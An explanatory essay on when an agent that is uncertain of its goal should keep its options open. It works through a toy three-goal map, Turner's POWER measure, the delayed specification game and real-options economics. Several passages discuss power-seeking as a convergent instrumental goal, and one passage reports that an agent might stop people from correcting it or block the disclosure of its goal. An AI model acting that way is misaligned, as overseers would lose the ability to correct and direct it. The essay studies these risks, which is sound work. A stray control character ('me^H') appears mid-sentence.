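# When uncertainty about its goal gives an agent reason to keep its options open

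## Why an agent that knows its goal takes the shortest path

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards how to act. At each step the program, or *agent*, is in some *state* of its environment and chooses one of the *actions* available there. The state and action together determine the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns every state an action, or a probability for each action. Rewards usually count for less the later they come, and the *discount factor*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward of 1 that comes after n steps counts as γⁿ now. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected discounted reward.

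Ordinary reinforcement learning fits a policy to a single reward function. A *goal-conditioned agent* has a policy that also takes a goal as input, so one trained agent can do many jobs. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presents an early learning algorithm for such agents. The standard example is a delivery robot that people send to one place after another. In *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling describes its task as special because the agent must reach one particular situation as soon as possible and is rewarded only for reaching it. The set-up has changed little since. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026), the agent receives a goal at the start of each run. Completing that goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while completing any other goal earns no reward.

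One respectable argument that every agent should keep its options open does not extend to an agent that knows its goal. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) proposes a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures, roughly, how much an agent can do to its surroundings and then perceive itself to have done. The paper points out that sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all amount to having more options. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open at the moment. Empowerment is appealing because it can be computed without knowing what the agent is after. This also limits where the proposal applies, since the hypothesis that Salge and colleagues state about evolved organisms covers behaviour "in absence of specific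 goals".

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have made the related claim that training an agent on a wide range of tasks might lead it to want resources and knowledge for their own sake, because both help with most tasks and training might keep rewarding their pursuit. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, lists drives to learn, to accumulate resources and to break out of repetitive situations as ones that could arise this way, but adds the objection that such drives are rather specific compared with everything else that might go along with reward in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes the same suggestion about resources. Keeping one's options open is also useful for many goals, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists it among the proposed *convergent instrumental goals*, which are means that serve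 a very wide range of ends.

These claims are about what an agent retains from training. Training tends to reinforce what earns reward, so it helps to first ask whether an optimal agent would keep its options open at all. The answer depends on what the agent knows when it acts, as a very small example can show.

### The three-goal map

The map has five places: a start, a hub and three goals. From the start, the agent can move to the hub or directly to goal 1. From the hub, it can reach any of the three goals in one move. It can also stay put at the start or the hub, which counts as a move. Every move succeeds. Reaching the right goal after n moves is worth 0.9ⁿ, so γ is 0.9. Reaching a wrong goal is worth nothing, and the agent can't leave a goal to try another.

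Suppose the agent learns its goal before its first move. The table shows the most it can then obtain after each possible first move.

| Known goal | Directly to goal 1 | To the hub | Stay put for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Goal 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Goal 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

An agent that knows its goal is goal 1 goes there directly and collects a reward of 0.90. It can then never reach goals 2 and 3, but this doesn't reduce its reward, because reaching them would earn it nothing. Going through the hub would give it access to those goals but a reward of only 0.81, which is 10% less.

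With goal 2 or goal 3, the agent moves to the hub because the only path to its goal goes through it. The hub is also the only place from which the agent can reach any of the three goals in one move, so someone who saw only this first move might wrongly conclude that the agent was keeping its options open. If the map had a direct move from the start to goal 2, an agent with goal 2 would take it and bypass the hub.

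Discounting is equivalent to a constant risk of being cut off, as Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL*, a method for learning such values from recorded data. If the run ends at each step with probability 1 − γ, the value of a state is the probability of reaching the goal before the run ends. On the map, every step carries a one-in-ten risk that the run stops, so the agent with goal 1 gets there 90% of the time by the direct move and 81% of the time through the hub.

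### Where the other goals drop out

The entries in the table come from a *value function*. Write V(s, g) for the most that an agent in state s can expect when its goal is g. In the formulation that Chowdhury and colleagues use, where the task ends on arrival, two rules determine it:

- V(g, g) = 1
- for any other state s, V(s, g) = γ × the highest expected value of V(s′, g) that some action in s can secure, where s′ is the next state.

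In a deterministic environment, these rules give V(s, g) = γᵈ, where d is the smallest number of steps from s to g. A shorter route has a higher value, so the optimal policy takes the shortest one.

These rules refer to only one goal, g. They use the next state's value *for g*, which doesn't depend on how many other goals the agent could reach from there. If we remove the hub's moves to goals 2 and 3, or make a hundred more goals reachable from the hub, the start and the hub are both still worth 0.90 to an agent with goal 1, and the direct move is still best by the same margin. An agent that cared about the other goals would need an additional term in its value function, and a single fixed goal doesn't supply one.

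The value function shows whether a place is a useful stage on the way to a goal. For any intermediate place w, V(s, g) is at least V(s, w) × V(w, g), because going through w is one of the available routes. The two are equal when w lies on a shortest route. On the map, the hub has a value of 0.9 from the start, and each goal has a value of 0.9 from the hub, so the product is always 0.81. For goal 2, this equals the value of the start, so the hub is on the shortest path. For goal 1, the value of the start is 0.90, so the hub is a detour. Other goals can also be useful stages. While pursuing its assigned goal, the agent in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions* can switch for 32 steps to behaviour it has learned for another goal, but it still gets no reward for reaching that other goal.

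Training on many goals does not bring in the missing term if the agent is told its goal before it acts, even though its score is an average over all the goals. Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization*, evaluate an agent this way. They draw a goal at random, give it to the agent at time zero, and average the results over all goals. Because the policy takes the goal as an input, it can make a different first move for each goal and doesn't have to compromise between them. A policy that is best for each goal separately is therefore also best on average. On the map, with the three goals equally likely, the best average from the start is (0.90 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.84. The agent achieves this by going directly to goal 1 when that is the goal and through the hub otherwise.

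The *goal prior*, the probability the agent gives to each possible goal before it learns which one it has, therefore doesn't affect any of these choices. Even if goal 2 comes up 98 times in 100, an agent that has just learned it has goal 1 should still take the direct move.

The argument requires that arriving later be worth less than arriving sooner. Discounting ensures this, and so does a fixed penalty per step. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) sets γ to 1 and subtracts 1 for every step before arrival, so the best value is minus the length of the shortest path. On the map, that would make the direct move to goal 1 worth −1 and the route through the hub −2, which gives the same ranking. The ranking can fail when arriving sooner has no benefit. Modirshanechi and colleagues also consider tasks in which the agent is rewarded only for being at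 the goal at exactly step K. With K = 2 and goal 1, an agent on the map can go directly and wait there for a step, or go through the hub and arrive on time, and it earns 1 either way. Both routes are optimal, so the agent has no reason to avoid the hub or to prefer it. If it favours the hub, the explanation must be how it breaks ties.

### Keeping one goal reachable and keeping many reachable

When moves can fail, the quickest route may not be the best one, even for an agent that knows its goal. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe an agent that has to cross a river, either by a jump that usually fails or by a bridge that takes longer. The value function accounts for the risk of failure by averaging over outcomes, weighted by their probability. In an example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the only action from one state leads with equal probability to a place one step from the goal or to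 a place where the only way forward is a ten-step corridor. With γ at 0.99, the state is worth 0.938, whereas a method that counts only the better outcome would value it at 0.980.

The risk of an irreversible slip can give an agent with a known goal a reason to prefer well-connected places, even if it has no use for other goals. If the direct move to goal 1 slips one time in five and lands the agent in goal 2, which it cannot leave, that move is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The hub is still worth 0.81, so an agent with goal 1 now goes there instead. The two options are equal at a slip rate of one in ten, and above that rate the agent prefers the hub. It does so only to protect its access to goal 1, and would still go to the hub if the moves from there to goals 2 and 3 were removed, although to an observer it appears to be keeping every goal open.

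*Option-preserving behaviour* here means choosing an action because it leaves more possible goals reachable, even though another action would be better for the goal that is now most likely. An agent with this motive would no longer favour the hub if the moves to the other goals were removed. We often cannot tell from a single choice whether an agent went to the hub to keep its options open or because the hub was on its shortest path, but we can find out by changing what else is reachable.

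The best-known example in the literature on AI risk is about keeping one goal reachable. Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" means that a machine with a simple errand has reason to stay in working order. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that survival is useful to this machine only until it has fetched the coffee. The paper focuses on agents whose goals cover long periods and wide ranges of situations, which by the same reasoning would have reason to seek tools, resources and allies on a far larger scale. So an agent can know its goal and still seek extensive means to it. If the goal is demanding enough, nearly every path to it may pass through something like a hub. But the agent values the hub only for that one goal, and it will give up any option that does not serve the goal as soon as doing so saves a step.

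*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. This can be mistaken for a result about agents that are uncertain of their goals. "Most" refers to a count of reward functions, and each agent in the count has one of them, acts optimally for it, and is as sure of its goal as the agents in the table above. A particular agent may still do best by taking the route with fewer options. In one of the paper's examples, the right-hand side of a small environment offers more options than the left, but if the reward lies only at a state on the left, going left is optimal with probability 1. Similarly, a state can score highly on POWER, the paper's measure of a state's power, without offering many options. POWER is a normalised average, over a distribution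 of reward functions, of the best return obtainable from that state, excluding the current step's reward. If the distribution puts all its weight on a reward at a dead end, the dead end gets the maximum score.

Tarsney models final goals as randomly generated to represent our ignorance of what the agent wants. The agent itself already has a utility function and maximises its expected utility. On the three-goal map, an outsider who had to bet on the first move without knowing the goal should bet on the hub, because two of the three goals require that move, even though no agent on the map is trying to keep its options open.

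*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar point from a sceptical position. It argues that even if power would raise the chance of achieving many goals, concluding that agents will seek power requires further argument. On the map, for example, the hub is useful for all three goals in the sense that an agent could reach any of them from there, but an agent with goal 1 still has no reason to go there.

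All of this concerns the best policy, and trained agents can fall short of it in ways that resemble option-preserving behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) put an agent built on a language model into small grid worlds. Where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and succeeded every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, and the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. In a layout with two paths it leaned towards the one with the key and collected it 67.3% of the time. One could describe this as gathering resources in case they come in handy. But the agent knew its goal, and in the version without a door there was nothing for the key to open. A learned association between keys and doors seems to me^H

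 the likelier explanation than any regard for future goals.

### When the agent does not know its goal

The table assumes that *disclosure*, the moment the agent is told its goal, comes before the first move. If disclosure comes one move later, the agent must leave the start or wait there while its goal could still turn out to be goal 2, so entering goal 1 becomes risky. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies agents that learn their true objective only after a delay, and concludes that they should remain able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives.

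The agent may also never be told its goal. It must then choose every move using only its prior over goals, without ever learning which of the goals it kept within reach was the right one.

In other cases nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to infer the goal from evidence, such as what a person does or asks for. The agent's own actions may affect how much it learns.

Finally, the goal may change. In the grid where Kaelbling tested her algorithms, the goal moves to a new place, chosen uniformly at random, as soon as the agent reaches it. The agent always knows its current goal but not the next one, which it will have to reach from wherever the last trip ended.

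## What changes when the goal is disclosed late or never

Suppose the agent on the three-goal map considers the three goals equally likely and learns which one it has right after its first move. If it moves to the hub, every goal is then one step away, so it arrives after two moves and the plan is worth 0.81. If it stays at the start, it needs two moves for goal 1 and three for goal 2 or goal 3, counting the stay, which averages (0.81 + 0.729 + 0.729) / 3 = 0.756. Moving directly to goal 1 succeeds one time in three and is worth 0.90 / 3 = 0.30.

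Going to the hub is now by far the best first move. An agent that learned its goal before moving would average 0.84 on this map. The delay lowers that average by only 0.03 if the agent goes to the hub first, but by 0.54 if it goes directly to goal 1.

The agent should prefer the hub even when it has a good idea of what its goal will be. If goal 1 is 60% likely, the direct move is worth 0.54 and the hub is still worth 0.81. Only an agent more than 90% sure of goal 1 should go there directly. Below that level, an agent that thinks goal 1 is the most likely should still take the slower route through the hub so that it can reach the other two goals, which is option-preserving behaviour in the strict sense. This preference depends on the hub's access to those other goals. If we remove the hub's moves to goals 2 and 3 and make the goals equally likely again, the hub is worth only 0.27, and the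 agent should go directly to goal 1 as a guess.

### The delayed specification game

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* describes this situation in general terms as a delayed specification game between a person and an assistant. In an assistance game, as *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it, the two act in the same environment and share a reward function, but the assistant starts out uncertain what that function is. Usually the assistant can learn from what the person does. For example, in the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the assistant sees only the person's actions and has to infer everything else from them. The delayed specification game removes this source of information, so the assistant knows nothing about the goal beyond its prior until the person announces it.

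The game runs as follows.

1. Chance picks a reward function R, which gives every state a number, from a known probability distribution. This distribution is the goal prior, extended from single goals to whole reward functions. The person sees R and the assistant does not.
2. At each step, both see the current state and the assistant chooses an action. The person either does nothing or announces R in full. The person's choice has no effect on which state comes next.
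3. The announcement comes at a random step t. The chance that it comes at a given step does not depend on anything the assistant has done.
4. The assistant's score is the total discounted reward under the true R, counted from the first step. This includes rewards from before the announcement, which the assistant earns without seeing them.

After the announcement, the assistant knows its goal. Because the announcement is always true, the assistant can do no better than follow an optimal policy for R from then on. The remaining choice is which policy to follow before the announcement, which the paper calls the *prefix policy*. If the announcement always comes at step 0, the assistant never uses its prefix policy, so any prefix policy is as good as any other.

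The paper gives two everyday examples. A ride-hailing driver without a passenger may wait near many likely customers, and before opening, a restaurant may prepare for a range of likely orders. In both cases, the next customer supplies the goal.

The game leaves out much of what happens in these examples. A real driver's position affects which customers the service assigns and how soon, whereas the assistant cannot affect the announcement or its timing. The assistant also learns nothing from the person's silence, because the timing is the same for every goal. After ten silent steps, it gives each goal the same probability as at the start. The paper acknowledges that its model of the person is simplistic, but the model isolates the effect of learning the goal late, because the assistant cannot do anything to learn it sooner.

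### POWER

A good prefix policy has to take account of how well placed the agent will be when it learns its goal. Turner and colleagues measure this with POWER. A plain average of the best returns obtainable from a state would have two defects as a measure of what the agent can do. It would include the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, and it would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The definition of POWER corrects both:

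POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, R) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from state s when its reward function is R, and E is the average over the prior. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current step. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ / (1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into a weighted average reward per step. POWER is therefore on the same scale as the rewards and cannot exceed the average, over the prior, of the largest reward in any state.

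In one of the paper's examples, the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The POWER of a dead end is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other place and stay there, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the other place only every second step, POWER is lower, about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. A third place to stay would raise the 2/3 to 3/4, and a fourth to 4/5, so under this prior each additional option adds less than the one before.

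Turner and colleagues define POWER for rewards that arrive at every step, whereas the three-goal map gives a single reward on arrival. To convert the map's reward to their form, we give the agent 1 for every step it spends at the right goal and multiply the total by 1 − γ, which is 0.1. Arriving after n moves is still worth 0.9ⁿ. With equal priors, the hub has a POWER of 1, the start 0.933 and goal 1 only 0.333. The hub has the maximum because an agent there can reach the right goal in one step, whichever goal that is, and stay there.

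### How the value of a plan splits at disclosure

The main theorem of the delayed specification game divides the value of a prefix policy into the reward the agent earns while it waits and how well placed it is when it learns its goal. The proof is short. Let s₀ be the first state, s₁ the state after one move, and so on, and suppose the agent learns its goal at step t.

Through step t − 1, the agent follows its prefix policy and collects R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁). From step t on, it acts optimally for R, which is worth γᵗV\*(sₜ, R).

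Next, we average over all the reward functions R could be. Before disclosure, the agent has not seen R, so its moves are the same for every R. Each R(sᵢ) therefore averages to R̄(sᵢ), the mean reward of that state over the prior. After disclosure, the agent can act differently for each R, so the second part averages to γᵗE[V\*(sₜ, R)], the discounted mean of the best values.

Finally, rearranging the definition of POWER gives

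E[V\*(s, R)] = R̄(s) + (γ / (1 − γ)) × POWER(s).

We substitute this into the second part and multiply everything by 1 − γ, so that values are on the same scale as rewards. The result is

value = (1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × POWER(sₜ)],

where E now averages over the possible disclosure times and, if moves can fail, over the paths the agent might take. The reward for the state in which the agent learns its goal counts as part of the waiting, because POWER leaves out the current step.

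When disclosure comes after one move, the theorem gives the same values as the direct calculation.

| First move | Mean reward up to disclosure | POWER where disclosure finds the agent | Discounted POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to goal 1 | 0.03 | 0.333 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| To the hub | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Stay put for one step | 0 | 0.933 | 0.756 | 0.756 |

Only the direct move can earn a reward before the goal is disclosed. That chance is worth 0.03, but taking it lowers discounted POWER by 0.54 compared with going to the hub.

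As disclosure moves later, discounting reduces the value of being well placed. An agent that waits at the hub and learns its goal after k moves in total arrives after k + 1 moves. Waiting is worth 0.729 if disclosure comes after two moves, 0.531 after five and 0.314 after ten. If disclosure comes after eleven moves, waiting is worth 0.282, which is less than the 0.30 from guessing goal 1 at once. So the agent should wait if disclosure comes within ten moves and otherwise guess at once.

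If the agent knows exactly when disclosure will come, it only needs to be at the hub by then. If disclosure comes after the fifth move, for example, the agent can stay at the start for four moves and go to the hub on the fifth without losing anything, because neither place gives any reward and only the POWER of its position at disclosure matters. So an agent that will choose its position to keep its options open may show no sign of this until the last move before disclosure.

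### When one part of the trade-off drops out

If R̄ is the same for every state, the agent earns the same average reward wherever it waits, so it should choose its moves solely to maximise discounted POWER at disclosure. R̄ is the same everywhere when the rewards of different states are drawn independently from the same distribution. On the three-goal map R̄ varies, because each goal has a mean reward of 1/3 and the start and hub have none.

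POWER is also all that matters when γ is 1. The theorem then concerns average reward over an endless run, which doesn't depend on what the agent earns during a finite wait. On the map, the POWER of the start rises to 1, the same as the hub's, because arriving a step later no longer lowers the agent's average reward. The POWER of goal 1 stays at 1/3. The agent can wait at the start or the hub, and the only mistake is to enter a goal before disclosure. The ten-move limit also disappears, since an agent that doesn't discount should wait even a million moves if it is sure to learn its goal eventually.

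At the other extreme, POWER can be the same everywhere, and then the agent should collect as much mean reward as it can while it waits. This happens, for example, when the agent can go from any place to any other in one move and can stay wherever it likes, so every place has the maximum POWER. Even if the agent is completely unsure what its goal will be, it has no reason to preserve its options, since nothing it does can reduce them.

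The proposition as printed sums the mean reward only up to the step before disclosure. Its proof and the main theorem also include the reward at the step of disclosure, and that version must be the right one. If disclosure came after one move, the shorter sum would contain only the starting state's reward, so the first move would appear not to matter, even though it determines which state's reward the agent collects next.

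POWER is rarely exactly equal everywhere, but it is often nearly equal when moves are easy to undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one certain move, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 0.1 when γ is 0.9 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent can therefore choose between such states based on small differences in mean reward. By contrast, entering goal 1 on the map is irreversible and cuts the agent's POWER from 0.933 to 0.333.

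If both R̄ and POWER are the same in every state, all of the agent's actions before disclosure are equally good. The same is true if γ is 0, because only the first state's reward counts and no action can change it.

### A constant chance of disclosure

In general, the best prefix policy depends on how long the agent has already waited. The delayed specification game is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state, here the reward function. Such problems are usually very hard to solve. The game becomes much easier if the person announces the goal with the same probability p after every move. The agent then expects to wait as long after twenty silent moves as it did at the start, so it doesn't need to track time and can follow one fixed rule for each state.

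To find this rule, consider what happens when the agent arrives in state s without yet knowing its goal. With probability p, the person announces R at that moment, and everything from there on is worth E[V\*(s, R)] on average. With probability 1 − p, the person stays silent, the agent earns the mean reward R̄(s), and the wait continues. Each further step of waiting is therefore subject to ordinary discounting and also to the chance that the wait has ended. The paper proves that the best prefix policy is the optimal policy for an ordinary decision problem with

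- reward R′(s) = (1 − p) × R̄(s) + p × E[V\*(s, R)]
- discount factor (1 − p) × γ.

This new problem has no hidden goal, because R′ is a fixed reward function that the agent can compute in advance from its prior. Standard methods solve such problems efficiently. Dividing R′ by 1 − p shows that one unit of mean optimal value counts for as much as p / (1 − p) units of mean reward. With a 50% chance of disclosure per step, the two count equally, and with a 10% chance, mean optimal value counts a ninth as much. Attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects, similarly weighs the reward for a task against the agent's ability to pursue other goals.

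On the map, with a reward of 1 for each step at the right goal, the mean optimal value is 9 at the hub and 10/3 at goal 1. So R′ is 9p at the hub and (1 − p)/3 + 10p/3 at goal 1, which simplifies to 1/3 + 3p. The agent can stay in either place indefinitely and reach either in one move, so it should go wherever R′ is larger. The hub is better when 9p is greater than 1/3 + 3p, which is when p is greater than 1/18, or about 5.6%.

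With a 10% chance of disclosure after each move, going to the hub and waiting is worth about 0.43, and with a 50% chance it is worth 0.74. If the chance is just below 5.6%, the agent should go straight to goal 1 without waiting for the announcement. Above 5.6%, it should wait at the hub however long the announcement takes, because its prospects at each step are the same as when it started waiting.

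If an agent has a 5.6% chance per move of being told its goal, it waits 18 moves on average, and waiting is exactly as good as guessing. If the agent knows the delay in advance, even eleven moves is too long to wait. The difference comes from discounting. An announcement that comes earlier than average helps the agent more than one that is late by the same number of moves hurts it, because rewards far in the future are worth little. At the 5.6% rate, there is a 44% chance that the announcement comes within the first ten moves. Whether an agent should keep its options open therefore depends on the spread of possible delays as well as their average.

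When a designer has only a rough idea of the average delay, the paper recommends the constant-chance model with p equal to 1 divided by that average, because this model assumes less about the timing than any other distribution with the same average.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) had already modelled a constant chance, 1 − γ at every step, that an unknown future task begins. Every state is equally likely to be that task's goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* treats this model as approximately a special case of its theorem.

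Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for what it could still do later has an incentive to take food away from a person who is eating, because any future task that involves the food is about to become impossible. The same reasoning applies to POWER in the delayed specification game. The agent loses from any event that leaves it worse placed when it learns its goal, even if someone else causes that event for good reasons. On the three-goal map, nothing happens unless the agent moves, so keeping its options open means not entering a goal too soon. In a changing environment, it may mean stopping other people from doing things.

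The model also assumes that the announcement will come whatever the agent does. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* warns that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or might wander so far off that they can no longer reach it. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner groups the delayed specification game with his proposals for limiting an agent's impact, separately from the results on power-seeking, but both use the same measure, POWER. In the game, POWER is useful to the person because the agent will eventually use it for the person's true goal. If the agent could block the announcement, the theorem would no longer guarantee that benefit.

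### When disclosure never comes

The later the agent learns its goal, the closer γᵗ⁺¹ is to zero, and the less value there is in being well placed when that happens. If the agent will never learn its goal, only the mean reward matters, so it should act as if R̄, the average of all the reward functions it might have, were its actual reward function.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007) prove the underlying result in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has watched an expert and formed a probability distribution over the expert's possible reward functions. It must choose a policy that loses as little as possible, on average, compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Searching for this policy directly would be difficult, but they show that the agent can instead find an optimal policy for the mean reward function.

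The proof starts with a fixed policy and starting state. Together with the environment, these determine the expected number of visits to each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by its discounted number of visits. Because the visits don't depend on the rewards, averaging the policy's value over all possible reward functions gives its value under the average reward function, R̄. This holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest average value is also the best one for R̄.

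This argument works only if the agent follows the same policy whatever its true reward function is. An agent that will learn R can follow different policies for different R, so its visits can depend on the rewards. At the hub, an agent that learns its goal can go to the right place every time, which is worth 0.90, while one that never learns it must pick one goal for all three cases, which is worth 0.30. Learning the goal is therefore worth 0.60 at the hub. It is worth 0.54 at the start and nothing inside goal 1, where the agent can no longer use the information. These differences are why a late-informed agent should care where it is when it learns its goal. Without disclosure, they don't arise, so the agent gets no option value from staying at the hub.

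On the map with equal priors, the mean reward function assigns each of the three goals a third of its original reward. An agent with this reward function should go to the nearest goal. Moving directly to goal 1 is worth 0.30, whereas going through the hub and then picking a goal is worth 0.27. The agent should therefore give up access to two of its three possible goals to arrive one step earlier. It takes the same route as an agent that knows its goal is goal 1, even though it is as uncertain as the agent that goes to the hub to wait for instructions.

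An agent that never learns its goal may still go to the hub if its prior makes a goal beyond the hub likely enough. If goal 2 has a probability of 50% and goals 1 and 3 have 25% each, going through the hub to goal 2 is worth 0.405, while moving directly to goal 1 is worth 0.225. The agent then goes to the hub only because it is on the way to goal 2.

The contrast is greatest when every state has the same mean reward. An agent that will never learn its goal then has no reason to prefer one policy over another, even if one leads straight into a dead end. If the same agent expected to learn its goal later, it should choose its moves entirely for their effect on discounted POWER.

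An agent can also respond to permanent uncertainty by choosing a compromise, which is easy to confuse with keeping its options open. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) extends the mean-reward result to a robot that first learns from a person and then has to act alone, with no further evidence about what the person wants. In the paper's example, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each, but it does not know how much the person values paperclips relative to staples. A paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

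Suppose the robot has seen the person make two staples and concludes that θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3. The mean is 1/6, so the robot should act as if θ were 1/6. Making 90 staples is then worth 75, compared with 50 for a mixed batch of 50 of each item. If the robot has no evidence and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the mean is 1/2, and 90 of either item is worth only 45. The robot should then make the mixed batch, which is worth 50 whatever θ is.

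The robot chooses the mixed batch because it does reasonably well under every possible preference. This is hedging rather than keeping options open, since the robot will never learn θ and has no later decision to make. Hedging requires an outcome that is acceptable for many goals. An agent keeps its options open by moving to a position from which it can still reach the right outcome after it learns what that is. The three-goal map has no compromise outcome, but we could add a place one move from the start that gives a reward of 0.4 whichever goal is the true one. Going there would be worth 0.36, so an agent that will never learn its goal should choose it over guessing goal 1. An agent that will learn its goal after its first move should still go to the hub, which is worth 0.81.

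## What real-options theory adds: irreversibility, learning and the price of waiting

Economists worked out the choice between the hub and the direct move long before anyone posed it for artificial agents, using land and factories as examples. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a piece of wilderness that someone wants to develop, when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. Development is permanent, but an owner who waits a year can still build, and may know more by then about how much people will value the wilderness. Leaving the land wild is therefore worth more than it seems to a planner who ignores the chance of learning. Economists call this extra worth *quasi-option value*. Even a planner who cares only about the average outcome should count it, because it doesn't come from a dislike of risk.

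Henry (1974) proved in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* that planners make irreversible decisions too often if they treat every uncertain quantity as if it were certain to equal its expected value. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*. An agent that did the same on the three-goal map would act on its mean reward function and move directly to goal 1, even if it was about to learn its goal.

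*Real-options theory* applies this reasoning to business investment. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Similarly, a firm that could build a factory can choose when to pay the cost of building it, or never build it. The standard account is Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

### A factory that can wait

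The simplest example is a factory that makes widgets. *TIØ 1*, Siddiqui's lecture course on energy markets, works through it with these numbers. The factory costs 1,600 to build and then produces one widget a year forever, at no running cost. The firm cannot resell the factory. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will move to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so money received a year from now counts for 1/1.1 of its face value, much as γ discounts a delayed reward.

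If the firm builds now, it expects to earn 200 this year and an average of 200 in every later year. Those later earnings are worth 200/0.1 = 2,000 today. The investment is worth −1,600 + 200 + 2,000 = 600, so a firm that follows the traditional rule of accepting any project with a positive expected value would build.

If the firm waits a year, it can choose to build only if the price has risen. That plan is worth ½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1), or about 773. The option to wait adds about 173.

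This gain is the value of the news minus a smaller loss from the delay. Suppose the firm waited a year but then had to build whatever the price was. It would give up 200 of revenue and save about 145 by paying the building cost later, so the delay alone would cost about 55 and leave the plan worth about 545. If the price fell, building would lose the firm about 455 in today's money. With the news, the firm can avoid this loss, which has a probability of one half, so the news is worth about 227.

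We can divide up the value of waiting at the hub in the same way, using the values from the previous section.

| | Factory (rounded) | Three-goal map, equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 600 | 0.30 |
| Wait, then choose without any news | 545 | 0.27 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 773 | 0.81 |
| Price of waiting | 55 | 0.03 |
| Gain from the news | 227 | 0.54 |
| Option value, compared with committing now | 173 | 0.51 |

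Quasi-option value is the gain from the news before we subtract the price of waiting, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain in the last row. The names are easy to confuse, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two concepts relate. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule for when to invest: a firm should do so only when the cost of deferring the project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Here deferring costs 55 and the information is worth 227, so the firm should wait.

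Siddiqui finds that the firm should build at once if the current price is above about 249 when the price can rise or fall by 50%, and above 388 when it can rise or fall by 75%. Only the size of the possible fall affects this threshold. After a rise, a firm that built early and a firm that waited will both own a factory and sell at the same high price from then on, so a bigger rise benefits them equally. After a fall, only the firm that waited can still decide not to build.

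### What option value requires

The agent must expect to learn something that could change its choice, and to learn it while it can still act on it. Suppose next year's price will be 250 or 150 instead of 300 or 100. The average is the same, the price is still uncertain and the firm still cannot resell the factory. But even at 150 the factory would be worth 1,650 next year, more than it costs, so the firm would build at either price. Waiting is then worth only 545, and the firm should build now. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis accordingly treats the chance to learn as a separate requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

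To benefit from waiting, the agent must also be able to get the information without committing itself. Siddiqui points out that a firm facing technical uncertainty may do better to start the first phase of a project, because starting reveals what the project will cost. The chance to learn is then a reason to act sooner.

Some moves must also be costly to undo. If the firm could sell the factory back next year for the full 1,600, it could build now, keep the factory after a rise and sell it after a fall. That plan would be worth −1,600 + 200 + ½ × 3,000 + ½ × 1,600/1.1, or about 827, which is better than waiting. The two plans are equal at a resale price of 1,480, so a loss of 120 on resale, or 7.5% of the building cost, is enough to make building early no better than waiting. Even a reversible commitment can meet the requirement if reversing it is expensive enough relative to the price of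 waiting, which is low here.

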